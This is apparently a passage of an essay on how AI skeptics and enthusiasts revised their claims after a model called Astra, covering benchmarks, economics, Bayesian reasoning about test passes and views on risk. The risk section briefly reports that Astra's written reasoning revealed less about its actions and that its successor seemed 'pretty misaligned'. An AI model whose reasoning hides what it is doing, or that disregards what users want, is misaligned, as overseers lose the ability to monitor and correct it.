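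Mowshowitz (2026), who is usually quick to credit new models, reached a similar verdict on Astra's successor in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Marcus was therefore right to ask about robustness, and people who expected much more from AI were asking about it too.

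### From reasoning to money

By November 2026, Marcus was writing mostly about finance. He argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that the models cost too much to train and run, that competition had kept profits low, and that an investment bubble was bursting. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%.

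He had made this argument before Astra. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a financial dud, and he soon predicted that OpenAI would lose its lead because its competitors were using the same methods. OpenAI did lose its clear lead. He also admitted that he had been wrong about valuations, which stayed high much longer than he expected.

Falling share prices are poor evidence about what models can do. A company can sell an excellent product at a loss, and investors can overpay for a technology that works. Railways survived several crashes among the companies that built them. Share prices aren't a clear guide to demand either, since about a week before Astra's release Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year.

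Marcus's argument about reliability is more closely connected to his earlier claims. He cited studies in which companies got little return from AI, as well as examples of companies that rehired people after replacing them with it. He acknowledged that models might be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars in investment. Models could become much more reliable without proving him wrong, because his claim depends on how much investors have spent.

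### Hofstadter's reversal

Hofstadter changed his mind more than any other prominent skeptic. In 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless. In an interview the following summer, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that the experience was traumatic. He had always accepted that machines might in principle rival human intelligence, but had thought it was so far off that he didn't need to worry.

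No single test persuaded him. He described a series of goals he had thought were out of reach, including chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and even writing poetry. He also now thought he had been naive to believe that deep thinking couldn't come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, as they do when a language model computes its next token.

Hofstadter still disliked the models' writing after he came to think that their makers were getting close to human intelligence. In July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic objecting to a piece that GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he found empty and nothing like him.

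Hofstadter ran no new experiment, so his reversal adds little evidence about how models work. It matters more as evidence about his earlier argument. He had a theory of what thinking required, models seemed to think without meeting those requirements, and he decided the theory was probably wrong.

### Skeptics who changed less

Melanie Mitchell accepted the new scores and asked how the models had achieved them. In 2023 she had seen a large gap between models and people in abstract reasoning. When o3 matched people two years later, her team examined the rules behind its correct answers. She had already warned in 2022, before o3, that complex correlations might produce high scores.

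Kambhampati attributed the improvement to a change in the systems. In September 2024, his group called o1-preview's planning scores a "quantum improvement" and adopted a new name, large reasoning models, for systems like it. The distinction is reasonable because OpenAI had trained o1 differently from earlier models. But the later Gemini models planned well without the outside checker he had said language models needed, so his practical advice is less relevant now, whatever the models are called.

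LeCun makes a similar distinction between pure language models and systems that search for answers. Even by that distinction, his 2022 prediction about an object on a moving table was wrong, because the first version of ChatGPT answered correctly without any separate search. He still argues that AI needs a different design, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build one.

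Emily Bender sees no reason to change her view. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she still treats language models as machines that produce text without meaning. If that is true by definition, test scores are irrelevant to it, although a model passing a test could still be evidence against the prediction she and Koller made in 2020.

### When a new answer moves the goalposts

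The same reply to a test result can be a fair correction from one skeptic and an excuse from another, depending mostly on what each had said beforehand.

| Response | Example | Reasonable when | Unreasonable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | Hofstadter; Barnett and Besiroglu, who paid their bet early | The result contradicts the original claim | The skeptic treats one pass as proof of every related ability |
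| Credit to a different mechanism | Chollet on o3, LeCun on "pure" models | The claim was about a specific design, and the new part made the difference | "Language model" comes to mean any system that still fails |
| A harder test | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | The skeptic had already said what the old test left out | Every test becomes trivial once a model passes it |
| A move to reliability or economics | Marcus in November 2026 | The original claim was about reliability or cost | It replaces a refuted claim about ability |
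| Denial that tests matter | Bender | The skeptic doesn't cite failures as evidence either | Failures counted until a model passed |

When skeptics credit a model's success to a newly added part, researchers can sometimes check the claim by removing that part and testing again. ARC Prize tested Astra with and without OpenAI's memory features. Without them, Astra still scored about twice the previous record, so the features account for only a little over half of its improvement over that record.

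Skeptics can best defend a harder test if they also say what would end the series. Intenex, who was ready to call Astra AGI, asked people who disagreed what would still have to happen. Chollet had said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Soon after OpenAI released Astra, he announced that ARC-AGI-4 would come in the first quarter of 2027. The new test will be fair by his standard if ordinary people can do its tasks and models can't, but not if the tasks require unusual talent.

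Economic tests have also attracted people who never doubted the models' abilities. The blogger Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, called Astra a step change and wrote that "the only benchmark left is reality". He asked whether it would raise world output by 5% or 10% in a year. But he also argued that people and institutions change slowly, so even superhuman AI would take many years to transform the world. If he is right, low growth after a model's release is very weak evidence about the model.

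*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, uses real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to gauge expected growth without waiting for it to happen. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates.

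Real rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centers. Astra's release added little to the rise. He also points to a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term US government debt fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

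These figures measure what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. They may also think a model is extremely capable but doubt that businesses will use it well. Halperin called the models "astounding" and still denied that AGI had arrived. He had been making the argument about interest rates since 2023, so he wasn't using it as an excuse to dismiss Astra. It would be an excuse if a skeptic had claimed that models can't work out unfamiliar rules, then responded to Astra's scores by citing bond yields.

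### How far one pass should move a skeptic

A skeptic doesn't have to abandon a belief after one surprising result. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that a model lacks some ability. The skeptic thinks that a model without the ability would have a 10% chance of passing a certain test, by luck or through a shortcut, and that a model with it would have an 80% chance.

Now imagine 1,000 models for which these figures are right. The ability is absent in 900 of them, and 90 of those pass. It is present in 100, and 80 of those pass. Of the 170 models that pass, 90 lack the ability, which is 53%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

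(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.53.

After such a pass, a skeptic who was nearly certain that the ability was absent should therefore think it only slightly more likely to be absent than present. A skeptic who remained 90% sure of its absence would be reasoning incorrectly.

The result depends heavily on how easily a model without the ability could pass. Each case in the table starts from the same 90% belief and assumes that a model with the ability has an 80% chance of passing.

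| Chance of passing without the ability | Belief in absence after a pass | Belief in absence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 98% |
| 40% | 82% | 96% |
| 60% | 87% | 95% |

Arguments about contamination, shortcuts and harnesses are mostly about the first column. A skeptic who learns after a model passes that the test was easy to cheat may have good reason to move down the table. The designers of the Winograd schemas did something like this when they concluded that the test didn't require common sense. The skeptic must also apply the new estimate to earlier results, which means giving up a little of the confidence gained from past failures.

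A second pass on an equally good and independent test would lower the 53% to 12%. But passes are often not independent. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both use colored grids, so training on one may help with the other. Passing both therefore counts for less than passing the puzzles and the planning problems with random names.

The calculation also helps assess Chollet's post of January 2025. He thought a system with no fluid intelligence could hardly pass the first ARC test, so passing it was strong evidence that a system had some. Passing was much weaker evidence of human-level intelligence, because he thought a system far below that level could pass too. The two views are consistent, but his 2019 paper had not drawn the distinction so sharply.

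### Failed predictions by enthusiasts

Enthusiasts have had to revise their views too, though fewer have said so. Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025 is the clearest failure. In a 2025 essay, Marcus lists other failed predictions, such as those about driverless cars, which were still available in only a small share of the world's cities. He also quotes Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI".

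Altman introduced GPT-5 that August as something like an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users had expected AGI and were disappointed. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's odds of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. About 3,000 people signed a petition to get an older model back.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, the third time by Roytburg's count that he had announced AGI's arrival. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that definition in September. An enthusiast who drops a standard before anyone has met it is moving the goalposts as much as a skeptic who adds one afterward. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement. He did, because he sells the chips, but that doesn't settle whether he was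 right.

Enthusiasts and skeptics tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Enthusiasts often predict that something will happen by a certain date, and when the date passes they can say, sometimes correctly, that it is only late. For example, Marcus's complaint about unfulfilled scientific promises was fair in August 2025 but out of date by the end of 2026, at least for mathematics. Skeptics more often predict that a type of system will never do something, and a single success refutes that. Comparing the two sides by counting their failed predictions would therefore be unfair.

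### Views on risk

When Hofstadter changed his mind about what AI can do, he also changed his mind about which dangers worried him most. In his 2023 interview, he said it was conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, and that even if it didn't, it would make people seem insignificant beside something far more intelligent.

In March 2023, Marcus argued that the widespread use of unreliable AI was a more immediate danger than superintelligence. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, from December 2025, lists bias, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage among his concerns. He also said that developers can't really align language models, meaning get them to follow human intentions, because the models lack world models.

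After Astra's release, he became more worried about risks that nobody had identified yet and wrote, "I doubt the world is ready." One reason was that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing than earlier models' reasoning had. He did not say that extinction now concerned him more than present harms.

He also noted that Astra appeared easier to align, but wasn't sure why. In December he had blamed the alignment problem on a lack of world models, and he now thought Astra could build them, which may explain the improvement. But Mowshowitz found the next version "pretty misaligned", so better world models may not be enough.

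In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell argued against the claim that AI is an existential threat. LeCun expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, so his confidence about safety doesn't depend on doubts about AI's future abilities. Bender and Hanna regard predictions of extinction and utopia as two forms of the same hype, which they say distracts from harm that companies are already doing.
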